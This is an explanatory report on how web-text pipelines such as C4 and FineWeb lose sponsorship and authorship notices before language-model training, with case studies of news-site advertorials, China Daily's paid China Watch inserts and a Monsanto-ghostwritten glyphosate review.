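# Sponsorship and authorship labels in language-model training data

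## What the labels are and how training data loses them

Sponsorship and authorship labels are machine-readable records, attached to a language model's training documents, of who paid for each text and who wrote it. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. That text includes advertorials (advertisements made to look like news articles), papers whose named authors did not write them, commentary by people with undisclosed funders, and news scripted by governments. The original page often has a notice such as "Paid post", but the training file usually doesn't include one.

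Dataset builders and model developers can remove such text, keep it and label it, or leave the training data alone and have the model show its sources when it answers. To choose, they need to know how a model treats a document of unknown origin and how much of the record of its origin they could still recover.

### How a model learns from text

During pretraining a model does one exercise over and over. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe it as producing a distribution over the next token given the tokens before it, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model reads the start of a document and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability. Then it moves on by one token. Over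 a text of N tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

Each token has the same weight, 1/N. The formula has no term for who wrote the token, who paid for it or whether the sentence is true. "This heat pump halves your heating bill" therefore has the same weight whether it appears in a laboratory's test report or in the manufacturer's advertisement. Developers do filter out some whole pages and may repeat others they think valuable, and a text that appears a hundred times has roughly a hundred times the weight. But by default, training treats all documents within a web crawl as the same kind of evidence.

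Labels can still make a difference under this formula, because every prediction depends on the tokens that came before. If the words "Paid post" stand at the top of a document, the model can learn that a different sort of text tends to follow them. Researchers who train models with the web address in front of each document rely on the same mechanism. A disclosure at the foot of an article comes after the praise, so the model predicts the praise without it. The model can still learn that text of this sort tends to end in a disclosure, but that lesson is weaker and less direct.

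### A paid post on its way to the training file

In an invented example, Norvane, a maker of heat pumps, buys twelve articles from the *Ellery Courier*, a local news site. One has the headline "Why Ellery's homeowners are giving up gas" and the byline "By Dana Reyes", though a copywriter at Norvane's advertising agency wrote it. The words "Paid post" appear above the headline with Norvane's logo, which links to the company's site. The last line of the page, which is the same for all twelve articles, is "Norvane paid for this article. The Courier's newsroom had no part in writing it."

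Many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. It distributes its data in three file types: WARC files with the raw crawl, WAT files with metadata computed from it, and WET files with plain text only. The WARC copy of the Norvane article has everything the server sent, including the notice, the byline, the link behind the logo and the names the site's developer gave to each box on the page.

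The next step depends on the dataset. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is one of the oldest large ones, and Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) published its rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They started from the WET text of April 2019, in which the logo and the box names are already gone and "Paid post" is a bare line among menu items. Common Crawl was producing about 20 terabytes of such text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. To get the natural English, they kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They also dropped any page with fewer than five sentences.

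"Paid post" fails both line rules. An early version of the code that builds the dataset, which preceded Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* in the same repository, runs the punctuation test first, so the notice is removed at that step. A longer notice such as "Sponsored content from Norvane" is also removed, since it has four words and no full stop. The headline and byline are lost too, but the article is kept because its complete, well-punctuated sentences pass every test.

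The line at the foot has full stops and plenty of words, but the removal of duplicates can delete it. Raffel and colleagues describe the rule as discarding all but one copy of any three-sentence span that occurs more than once. Read literally, that rule might keep a two-sentence disclosure, because the sentence before it differs from article to article. The early code removes more. It compares whole lines across the dataset and, when the same line occurs at several addresses, keeps it at only one, chosen by an arbitrary calculation on the address. One of Norvane's twelve articles would keep its disclosure and eleven would lose it. Uniform wording is good practice for human readers, but the more uniform a publisher's disclosures are, the more of them this step removes. The code also deletes any line that contains a phrase such as "privacy policy" or "terms of use", so a disclosure that shares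 a line with the site's legal small print is deleted even if it is unique.

Each finished C4 record has three fields: the web address, the text and a timestamp. Hugging Face's example record describes a beginners' barbecue class in Missoula and gives the date, the $35 price and what the fee covers. The text reads like promotion, but the record has no field for who wrote it or whether anyone paid for it to appear. The main English version of C4 has about 365 million training documents in this format.

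FineWeb, which Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, extracts text differently but with much the same result. Penedo and colleagues found that the WET files kept too much boilerplate and menu text, so they went back to the WARC files and ran Trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to extract the main text of a page. A sponsorship notice closely resembles boilerplate because it is short, recurs across the site and sits outside the body of the article. Trafilatura's source code begins with a "rule-based deletion of targeted document sections" and then makes two passes to remove blocks that consist mostly of links. Those passes may remove a notice that is itself a link to the advertiser. The code also clears the attributes of each paragraph it processes, so a box name like "sponsor-label" is lost even when the words of the notice are kept.

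Whether a sponsorship notice is kept depends on how the developer named the box that contains it. Readability, a similar extractor by Mozilla, has a list of names that mark part of a page as unlikely to belong to the article. In Chromium's copy of the code, the list includes "sponsor", "banner", "sidebar" and names like "footer". Trafilatura can call a modified version of Readability, which may have a different list. A notice in a box named "sponsor-label" is probably more likely to be removed than one in a box named "topline", but nobody can tell from the displayed page which name a given newspaper used.

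A "Paid post" label that gets past the extractor can still be removed by later filters. Penedo and colleagues block adult sites by address, keep pages that a classifier scores as English with at least 0.65 confidence, and apply general rules on quality and repetition. They then apply C4's filters, except for the punctuation rule, which on its own removed around 30% of the tokens. Without that rule, the headline, the byline and a notice like "Sponsored content from Norvane" can all stay. They don't mention C4's three-word minimum in their summary of the filters, but if they kept it, it would remove the two-word label "Paid post".

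FineWeb removes near-duplicates between those two rounds of filtering, and for paid text this step may matter more than the line rules. It uses MinHash, which turns each document's overlapping five-word sequences into 112 short fingerprints, sorted into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in any one group. If two documents share a fraction s of their sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when s is 0.75 and over 99.9% when s is 0.9. Suppose forty sites in one snapshot run the same 600-word Norvane article and ten of them add the words "Paid post". The labelled and unlabelled copies differ in only a few sequences, so the program almost certainly groups them together and keeps one copy at random. There is a 75% chance that this copy never had a notice, and the address kept with it is that of the site it came from.

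*RefinedWeb*, an earlier dataset whose methods FineWeb builds on, goes further. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a second pass that cuts exact repeated sequences out of documents it otherwise keeps, which can remove a long standard disclosure. The problem also extends to languages other than English. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers the roughly 60% of documents that FineWeb's language filter rejected, and its pipeline starts with the same WARC files, the same kind of address blocklist and the same extractor.

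Builders choose each step to improve benchmark scores, not to hide sponsors. They train small models on the output and compare their scores, and cleaner text scores better. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, reports that Trafilatura and a faster alternative called resiliparse each gained at least 2.5 points on its composite score over the ready-made WET text. FineWeb's benchmarks test things like common sense and school knowledge, so a pipeline can drop every disclosure on the web without lowering its score.

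The filters do catch some advertising. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, the text left from a 2013 crawl had more ads, keyword lists and bad formatting than the text they had removed. They used what was left as a sample of low-quality text to design three filters of their own, which drop documents in which few lines end in punctuation, many lines repeat or most lines are very short. These filters catch crude advertising, but a competent copywriter's advertorial can pass them because it has the form of a good article.

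Outsiders can check very little of this for the largest commercial models. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, and that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawls.

The loss is at least partly reversible. According to the Skeptric blog post *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl*, WAT files keep the links and the information in a page's HTML head, WARC files keep the whole page, and an index leads from a website to its archived copies. C4 keeps each page's address and timestamp, which are enough for a builder to start looking. For the Norvane article, that search would turn up the notice, the link behind the logo and the last line. It would turn up little if an article's notice was part of a picture, and nothing if the page never named the sponsor.

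### Five facts a label might record

"Where did this text come from?" is a loose question, and five different facts can answer it.

| Fact | In the Norvane article | Where the raw archive has it | In the C4 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host site | The *Courier*'s domain | The page's address | Yes, in the address field |
| Publisher | The company that owns the *Courier* | Page footer or HTML head, if the site states it | Only if the article names it |
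| Named author | Dana Reyes | The byline | No |
| Real author | The agency's copywriter | Nowhere | No |
| Payer | Norvane | The logo's link and the last line | On one of the twelve articles |

The host site is the domain where the crawler found the page, and recording it takes almost no effort. The publisher is the organisation responsible for the text. The two often coincide, but a blogging platform hosts thousands of publishers and a newspaper group may run dozens of domains. The named author is whoever the byline credits, and the real author is whoever wrote the text. A program that fills in author labels from bylines therefore records claims of authorship, and in the Norvane case the claim is false. A sponsor label records the payer, which existing tools support least. Trafilatura can collect a page's title, author, date, site name, categories and tags, but has no field for a sponsor.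 It outputs even the author only if the user switches on an option, as its *Core functions* documents.

A label can mislead by recording the wrong fact. If only the Norvane article's host is recorded, the article takes on whatever reputation the *Courier*'s reporters have earned, which is what Norvane was paying for.

### What a sponsor label is worth, in numbers

A small calculation about evidence illustrates the case for labels. A reader starts with a 0.5 probability that a product is good. An independent reviewer praises 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones. A sponsored writer praises 95% of good products and 90% of bad ones, because praising the product is the job. By Bayes' rule, given the even starting odds, the probability that a praised product is good is the writer's rate of praise for good products divided by the sum of that writer's rates for good and bad products.

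| Who wrote the praise | Praises good products | Praises bad products | Probability of "good" after praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Sponsored writer | 95% | 90% | 0.51 |
| Unknown, half of each | 87.5% | 55% | 0.61 |

A reader who cannot tell the advertisement from the honest review assigns a probability of 0.61 after reading either one, which is too high for the advertisement and too low for the review. The error grows when this reader sees ten sponsored articles praising a product and treats them as separate opinions from the mixed pool, which raises the probability to 0.99. With labels, the same ten articles raise it only to 0.63, and even that is too high if one company ordered all ten.

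A sponsored claim may still be true. In this example, just over half of the products the sponsored writer praises are good. The label only changes how much the praise proves. An advertorial may also correctly explain how a heat pump works, what it costs and how long the warranty runs, and the sponsor's interest gives little reason to doubt most of that.

The calculation gives little reason to prefer labelling sponsored articles to removing them. If a builder deletes them all, the reader's estimate of the product's quality stays at 0.5, compared with 0.51 if they are labelled, and praise from independent reviewers counts for its full 0.80 either way. Any advantage of labelling must come from keeping the ordinary facts in sponsored text and from helping to answer questions about who has been promoting what. Showing sources at answer time leaves the model at 0.61, and the user has to discount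 the sponsored praise, which is possible only if the displayed page still has its sponsorship notice.

The result also depends on numbers that nobody has measured for the web as a whole. If sponsored writers were pickier and praised 85% of good products and 30% of bad ones, their praise would be worth 0.74, close to the independent reviewer's 0.80, and a label would hardly matter. Incomplete labels are also a problem. If labels catch half of the sponsored articles, independent reviewers account for two thirds of all unlabelled articles, including those that don't praise the product, and praise in an unlabelled article is worth 0.66, up from 0.61. The sponsored articles that escaped the label gain as much from this increase as the honest reviews do, so a labelling scheme that relies on disclosures would reward advertisers who do not disclose.

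Unlike this reader, a language model need not apply Bayes' rule to claims about heat pumps, because next-token prediction does not require it. The model may also recognize promotional text from its style alone, in which case the label adds little. Only experiments can settle whether models discount labelled text at all.

### Three benefits, and how to test for them

Advocates of labels could hope for three separate things, and each needs its own experiment. Penedo and colleagues tested their filters by training models that were identical except for their data, repeating the training with different random samples, and comparing the averages. The label experiments could use the same basic design, with labels as the difference in the data.

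Source attribution is a model's ability to identify which document or publisher a claim came from. To test it, an experimenter adds claims to the training data, each in exactly one known document, then asks the trained model for each claim's source with no documents in the prompt. The score is the share of correct answers. Some questions should ask about claims that appear in no document, where the correct answer is that the model has no source. Otherwise, a model that always names a plausible newspaper can score well.

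Resistance to influence concerns how far sponsored text shifts a model's answers in the sponsor's favour. An experimenter can measure it by comparing three models, one trained without the sponsored articles, one with them unlabelled and one with them labelled. If the first recommends Norvane in 20% of its answers, the second in 50% and the third in 29%, the articles caused a shift of 30 percentage points and the labels removed 21 of them, or 70%. The experimenter also has to check that independent reviews still influence the labelled model as much as before. A model that ignored all praise would score perfectly on resistance, but people want a model to have motivational vigilance, which means adjusting how much one believes a speaker according to the speaker's intentions and incentives.

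Honesty about contested claims applies where informed or interested parties publicly disagree, for instance over whether heat pumps save money in old houses. To answer honestly, a model should report the disagreement, attribute each position to the people who hold it, mention any stake on record and describe the state of the evidence. Graders can mark each of these separately. They also need a set of settled questions and should deduct points if the model invents a controversy, since a company with money at stake may want a settled matter to look open. A model can pass one of the three tests and fail another. For example, it might correctly name Norvane as the source of a savings figure and still repeat the figure as fact.

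## Paid articles in news outlets

An advertiser can reach a newspaper's readers with a paid article either by buying a link on the newspaper's site to an article on another domain, or by paying the newspaper to publish the article on its own site, as Norvane did. Readers may hardly notice the difference, but it matters for labelling because only the second kind of article shares the newspaper's domain.

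### Advertorials behind the ads

Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, measured how often news sites lead their readers to outside advertorials. They chose 450 news sites from around the world, each with between 150,000 and 3.6 billion visits a month. From October 2024 to February 2025, their crawler visited each site five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the United States. On each visit it opened the front page and five random inner pages, waited for the ads to load and identified them with ad blockers' filter lists. This produced 186,124 ad addresses, which led to more than 11,000 distinct pages.

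The researchers looked for what they call problematic advertorials, which show signs of deception such as fake testimonials, hidden disclaimers or a suspicious domain. They counted an ad only if it passed two tests, one of its landing page and one of its domain. For the first, they inspected 850 landing pages by hand, noted recurring pieces of code (such as a comment box built to look like Facebook's) and compiled 103 disclaimer phrases in seven languages. A program then searched every landing page for the code and phrases. For the second, they trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled ads. It used ratings from security services such as VirusTotal to predict whether a domain was suspicious.

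Over 10,000 ads passed both tests. Across all three locations, they appeared on 193 of the 450 sites (43%), including the Guardian, CNN and Euronews, and led to 302 domains. From any single location, between 34.7% and 36.6% of the sites showed at least one, which is the basis for the paper's "1 in 3" figure. The American visitor saw 223 advertorial domains, and the two European visitors saw 93 and 88. About 44% of the advertorials promoted health products or services, compared with 6% of ordinary ads.

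These figures are a lower bound. When the researchers tested the method on 731 new landing pages, it raised no false alarms but found only 60% of the 229 advertorials. In an earlier random sample of 1,000 ads, two reviewers agreed that 157 (about 16%) were advertorials, whereas the method flagged only about 5% of the full collection. Adjusting for the 60% detection rate would raise that 5% to 9%, which leaves part of the gap unexplained, so the true number may be higher still. The method also searches for disclaimers, so it is probably worst at finding advertorials that have none.

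The "1 in 3" figure is a share of sites and is a poor guide to the share of text. A site counted if at least one such ad appeared in about 30 page loads from one location.

Many of the advertorials are labeled as ads, but in places where few people will read the label. Typically, a short banner such as "Advertorial" appears at the top, and the full disclaimer comes 96% of the way down the page. About 42% of the disclaimers have less contrast with their background than web accessibility guidelines require, and 69% of disclaimers and banners are in type smaller than the page's median. The disclaimers are written at about an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level, compared with fifth or sixth grade for the sales text.

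Grey type on a grey background doesn't affect the training file, because a text extractor gets the same characters whatever their color. A label's position and repetition do matter, for the same reasons as with Norvane's notices. C4 drops lines like the one-word banner, the full disclaimer comes after the sales pitch, and stock sentences like "This website is an advertisement and not a news publication" recur across domains. The pitch itself should pass most filters easily. In samples of 300 pages each, advertorials had more text and much less page code than either ordinary ads or news articles.

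Bylines on these pages are also unreliable. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found one author, with the same name and photograph, on at least 11 domains, and concluded after checking that such authors were invented.

Nobody has reported how many of these pages are in Common Crawl. Many may be missing, because ads often load after the page opens, and a crawler that saves only the server's first response will not capture their links. Some of the domains also show a blank or unrelated front page to anyone who arrives without the full address. Dataset builders could check for the pages using the researchers' published list of 302 domains.

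The study leaves out paid articles that a news outlet publishes as part of its own content, and the researchers suggest them as future work. They mention a well-known case from 2013, when *The Atlantic* published a sponsored post praising the leader of the Church of Scientology in the same format as its journalism.

### China Watch

*China Daily*, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state, pays newspapers abroad to carry China Watch, a collection of articles by *China Daily* journalists. The prices are public because the paper's American distributor, as a foreign agent, has to report its spending to the US Justice Department.

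In June 2020 the distributor broke down its payments by outlet for the first time, covering November 2016 to April 2020. VOA (2020), the US government's international broadcaster, reported the largest payments, and The Daily Signal's *Chinese Propaganda Outlet Has Paid US Newspapers $19 Million for Advertising, Printing* listed several smaller ones. Mediaite's *Chinese State Media Paid $1.6 Million for Advertising from American Media Outlets* gives the payments for a later half-year, which Kerr (2021) dates to November 2020 through April 2021. The most recent figures come from China Daily Distribution Corporation's *Supplemental Statement* (2026). A dash means these sources list no advertising payment.

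| Outlet | Nov 2016–Apr 2020 | Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | Nov 2025–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | almost $6 million | – | – |
| *Washington Post* | nearly $4.6 million | – | – |
| *Foreign Policy* | $240,000 | $291,000 | – |
| *CQ Roll Call* | $76,000 | – | – |
| *New York Times* | $50,000 | – | – |
| *Des Moines Register* | $34,600 | – | – |
| *Time* | – | $700,000 | $123,000 |
| *Financial Times* | – | $371,577 | $210,360 |
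| *Globe and Mail* | – | $329,898 | – |
| *Los Angeles Times* | – | $272,000 | $136,000 |
| *USA Today* | – | – | $53,750 |
| Total | $11.0 million | $1.96 million | $0.52 million |

Because the periods differ in length, monthly averages are easier to compare. *China Daily* spent about $262,000 a month in the first period, $327,000 in the second and $87,000 in the third, though the first figure covers only US outlets. It evidently found other recipients when the two biggest dropped out, and its spending fell sharply only later.

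Some published totals for *China Daily*'s paid articles are too high because they include printing. *China Daily* also sells its own newspaper in the United States and pays local papers and printers to print it. The $19 million in The Daily Signal's headline includes over $7.6 million for this printing. The Washington Free Beacon counted $8.2 million between October 2020 and October 2023 as payment for publishing *China Daily*'s content, and named the *Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune* among the recipients. The 2026 filing lists both papers only as printers, so the $8.2 million probably includes printing too.

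A four-page insert in the *Des Moines Register* cost $34,600 in September 2018, shortly before the midterm elections. According to VOA, it criticized President Trump's tariffs and stressed how free trade benefited Iowa's farmers, and Trump accused China of meddling in the election. The insert was propaganda, but its message had some basis. An Iowa State University study at the time suggested that the trade war could cost the state's farm sector $2.2 billion.

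Other China Watch articles are much milder. *Young leaders drive environmental change* (Gui, 2026) profiles a 27-year-old who plants trees at the edge of a desert and a student who makes campus windows safer for birds. A supplement in the *Los Angeles Times* of June 29, 2025 covered an exhibition of Terracotta Warriors in Santa Ana, 8.2% growth in China's services trade and the damage that tariffs do to American business. A reader could check most of these facts. The bias is mainly in which subjects the editors choose, and a model trained on hundreds of such articles could absorb it even if every statement in them were true.

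In print, Gui's article has the word "ADVERTISEMENT" above it and the line "Presented by China Daily". A notice states that the distributor circulates the material on behalf of *China Daily* in Beijing and that the Justice Department has further information. The *Los Angeles Times* supplement has the same notice, which doesn't mention that the Chinese state owns *China Daily*. People have disagreed about whether such labels are enough. NTD's *Chinese Propaganda Outlet Paid Millions to Washington Post, Wall Street Journal* quotes a vice president of the *Post* who called the insert "clearly labeled advertising". It also quotes a 2018 report by scholars who found it hard to tell that the material was an ad.

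Britain's *Daily Telegraph* put China Watch in a branded section of its website. The International Tibet Network's list of links includes one of these articles, whose web address contains the folder names "sponsored" and "china-watch". The *Telegraph* also carried paid articles from People's Daily Online, another state outlet. BuzzFeed News' *A British Newspaper Has Given Chinese Coronavirus Propaganda A Direct Line* counted more than 50 of them and noted that all were free to read, while much of the newspaper's own coronavirus coverage was behind a paywall. A crawler without a subscription could therefore collect all of these articles but only part of the newspaper's own coverage.

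Several papers have stopped publishing paid content from Chinese state media. The *Washington Post* ran its last insert in 2019. The *New York Times* stopped accepting branded content from state-run media at the start of 2020 and deleted the articles it had already published, more than 200 according to the Washington Free Beacon. In 2020 the *Telegraph* ended a deal worth £750,000 a year, according to a *Private Eye* figure cited in Left Foot Forward's *Has the Telegraph finally stopped printing Chinese propaganda* (2020). It also removed the China Watch section from its website, according to the Central Tibetan Administration's *Content from China Watch, written by state journalists, has also been wiped*. The *Wall Street Journal* had cancelled China Watch by December 2020, according to the newsletter Contact's *Chinese Propaganda Dropped* (2020). *China Daily* was still paying the *Los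 Angeles Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Time* and *USA Today* in the six months to April 2026.

The sums paid are a poor guide to how much text is available for training. The *New York Times* received only $50,000 in the first period in the table but had over 200 of the articles on its website, though some may be older than that period. The *Wall Street Journal* received more than a hundred times as much, at least partly for printed inserts, which a web crawler can't collect.

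Some datasets predate the deletions. C4's text dates from April 2019, before the *Times* and the *Telegraph* removed any of these articles, so it may well include some of them. A dataset builder who opens a deleted article's URL today to look for a sponsorship notice will not find the page and would have to search for an archived copy.

### What a web address can separate

A domain label works well for outside advertorials. If a domain hosts advertorials and no journalism, a builder can label it once and the label will be right for every page. But the builder has to know about the domain, and more than half of the domains that Papadogiannakis and colleagues could date were less than two years old, so a list of such domains would need constant updating.

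A domain label can be worse than no label for paid articles on a newspaper's own site. In the earlier calculation, a reader who saw praise should assign a probability of 0.80 if an independent reviewer wrote it, 0.51 if a sponsored writer did, and 0.61 if the writer was unknown. Suppose that Norvane's articles and others like them make up 2% of the product articles on the *Ellery Courier*'s domain, and that independent reviewers wrote the rest. A reader who knows only the domain should then assign 0.79 after reading praise there. That is nearly correct for the independent reviews but much too high for the paid articles, where the correct probability is 0.51 and the reader would have assigned 0.61 without the label.

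The full address sometimes identifies a paid article. A rule that looks for "sponsored" among the folder names would have caught the *Telegraph*'s China Watch articles, and C4 keeps the address of each page. But this depends on how each publisher organizes its site. If the *Courier* files the Norvane article in the same folder as its home-improvement reporting, the address doesn't show that the article is paid, and the builder has to rely on the notice on the page.

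### How much web text is sponsored

Nobody appears to have measured this. The closest thing to a count comes from researchers who sort web pages by type. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to assign sample pages to 24 formats, trained a small classifier to imitate it, and ran the classifier on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text.

| Format | Share of tokens |
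|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% |
| News articles | 9.0% |
| Organizations' news and press releases | 3.4% |
| Spam and short ads | 2.2% |
| Organizations' "about" pages | 1.7% |

Product pages, organizations' announcements and "about" pages, and spam add up to 18.8%. Much of this is sponsored text in a broad sense, since companies pay for their own product pages. However, the total also includes pages from universities, charities and government agencies, and most of the pages make clear who published them. For example, a sponsor label would add little to a page about Norvane's heat pumps on Norvane's own site.

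The share of paid text that passes for independent writing matters more for labelling, but the 24 formats have no separate category for such text. Wettig and colleagues define a news article as one written by journalists and published by a news organization, but their classifier receives only the web address and the extracted text. If the extractor has removed the words "Paid post", the Norvane article probably counts as news. If 1% of the text in the news category were paid, that would be 180 million tokens, or 0.09% of the collection. If 10% were paid, the share would be 0.9%. There is no evidence to choose between these figures, and neither includes paid posts on personal blogs.

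The share also depends on how a builder collects and filters pages. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compares a crawl of British websites with a collection of pages that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times, and reports considerably more promotional text in the crawl. In the analysis by Wettig and colleagues, a filter that selects educational pages reduces product pages from 11.5% to 4.1% of the text and spam from 2.2% to 0.5%, but news articles only from 9.0% to 6.7%. Filters of this sort remove open selling more thoroughly than they remove articles, and advertorials are written as articles.

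The number of pages does not prevent a count of paid articles. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) labelled 23.6 billion Common Crawl pages in 12 categories, which took about a week on 512 processors. Two of the categories describe the type of page, and one of these copies the 24 formats. None of the 12 categories records who paid for a page or who wrote it.

The advertorial study also doesn't establish what share of web text consists of sponsored articles. It found 302 domains, compared with roughly 14.7 million in the collection that Wettig and colleagues sorted, but its method detected only domains behind ads on 450 news sites. Any claim that the share is large or small is therefore a guess.

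A random sample of about 9,500 pages would be enough for a first estimate of the share that had a sponsorship notice. If the true share were 1%, the estimate would be accurate to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reviewers would have to read the raw archived pages, and they would still miss every article whose sponsor never disclosed the payment.

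## Hidden authors and funders: a Monsanto-written review and think-tank commentary

Hidden authors and sponsors are usually discovered only when a lawsuit, a leak or a reporter exposes private records. In 2017 a lawsuit exposed the hidden authorship of one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. The paper was 17 years old by then, and its journal took another eight years to retract it.

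### The 2000 review and the 2017 emails

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety research on Roundup. Its named authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College; Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht; and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at a Canadian consultancy. They concluded that Roundup, as people used it or were likely to use it, "does not pose a health risk to humans". In the acknowledgements they thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and named several who had given "scientific support".

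In February 2015, Monsanto scientist William Heydens expected the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, to link glyphosate to cancer, and he was planning the company's response. In an email reproduced in *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018), he suggested that Monsanto "ghost-write" parts of a new paper and said outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

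The email became public in March 2017, in lawsuits brought by people who blamed Roundup for their non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. Kaurov and Oreskes recount in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* that, in other released emails, Monsanto employees praised one another for work on the manuscript, including "writing" it. AFP reported that one scientist asked whether the people who had worked on the review and another study could have Roundup polo shirts.

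This is strong evidence that Monsanto staff drafted a good part of the review, but nobody has established which parts. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the company's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgements disclosed it. New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that Williams broke its rule against ghostwritten papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer, says in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that he would expect the company to have given the authors written summaries of its studies, which he doesn't call ghostwriting. But if the three men only signed the review, he thinks the Monsanto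 staff "probably should have been authors".

Outright ghostwriting may be less common than other kinds of hidden sponsor influence. *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2023) analyses the emails behind three Monsanto review articles and a five-article journal supplement. It reports clear evidence in only two cases that people not named as authors drafted the manuscript. In much of the rest, Monsanto controlled the content in subtler ways, while the bylines and credits played down its part. To describe such an article, a label would need to record separately who planned, drafted and edited the text and who supplied the data, rather than name a single "real author".

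The supplement also shows why anyone labeling authorship can't simply copy a journal's disclosures, because they can be false. It appeared in 2016 in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, and its authors falsely declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts. Krimsky and Gillam found emails in which Heydens sent edits to the consultancy that managed the project and told it "what I think should stay, what can go".

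### How far the review travelled

Alexander Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, studied the review's influence in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025). They looked for citations in academic papers, in the Overton database of policy documents and on English Wikipedia, where they also read the edit histories. Kaurov told AgFunderNews in *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* that they used AI to process the text because there was too much to read by hand.

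The review ranked in the top 0.1% of the academic literature on glyphosate by citations. Retraction Watch gives 614 citations from one database, and other counts exceed 1,200. Most of the citing papers don't mention Monsanto's part in the writing. The vast majority of policy documents citing the review also "referenced it uncritically", according to the study, as quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026) reports that dozens of government documents cite it. One is a 2024 guideline from Health New Zealand, which cites the review as evidence of glyphosate's low acute toxicity, seven years after the emails came out.

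On December 1, 2024, three Wikipedia articles cited the review, and the article on glyphosate itself had cited it earlier. Several editors had tried to remove the citation or add a warning, but other editors reversed most of these changes. e_mln_e and Tilman Bayer (2025) recount in *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?* that the editors who reversed them argued that lawyers can cherry-pick emails, and that Wikipedia's rules for medical topics call for published scientific criticism before a source is removed. e_mln_e and Bayer fault Kaurov and Oreskes for not engaging with this argument, since looser rules would also let in unfounded health scares.

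Citations measure how far a paper reached, but they don't show that any regulator would have decided differently without it. Documents from before 2017 could not have mentioned the emails. Reach matters a great deal for training data, though, because the citing papers and the Wikipedia articles repeat the review's conclusion many times, usually under the name of someone who had no connection with Monsanto.

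Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal for a retraction in July 2025, and the notice appeared online in late November. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two editors-in-chief, cited Monsanto employees' apparent role as uncredited co-writers. He also objected that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, though other studies existed. The nutrition scientist Marion Nestle (2025) noted a further concern, that the authors may have received payment that the paper did not disclose. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that he could have acted in 2017, but nobody had brought the matter to him, and he described "two parallel information streams not connecting earlier". A dataset builder who took author labels only from journals would have had the same eight-year delay.

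Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis is examining two more papers, a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 review and says that he and Kier ignored any suggestions from manufacturers. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), a summary of a *Mother Jones* report, cites an internal memo from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The memo indicates that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote an influential 2013 paper, apparently the Kier and Kirkland review, and kept relying on it.

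The Greim case is odder because David Saltmiras, the Monsanto toxicologist who wrote in a 2015 memo that he "ghost wrote" the paper, is also one of its named authors. Bayer calls the ghostwriting allegations "absurd" and points to his name on the byline. A label listing the named authors and their employers would have been enough to show Monsanto's interest, but not how much of the text Saltmiras wrote.

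### What the retraction means for the science

Van den Berg took no position in the notice on whether glyphosate causes cancer, which toxicologists still dispute. IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, based on what it called limited evidence from people and sufficient evidence from animals. The EPA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), among others, have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer. They differ partly because IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it does so at the doses people get. The EPA is reviewing glyphosate again and took comments until November 23, 2026, according to the Organic Consumers Association's *Tell the EPA to Ban Glyphosate Now*.

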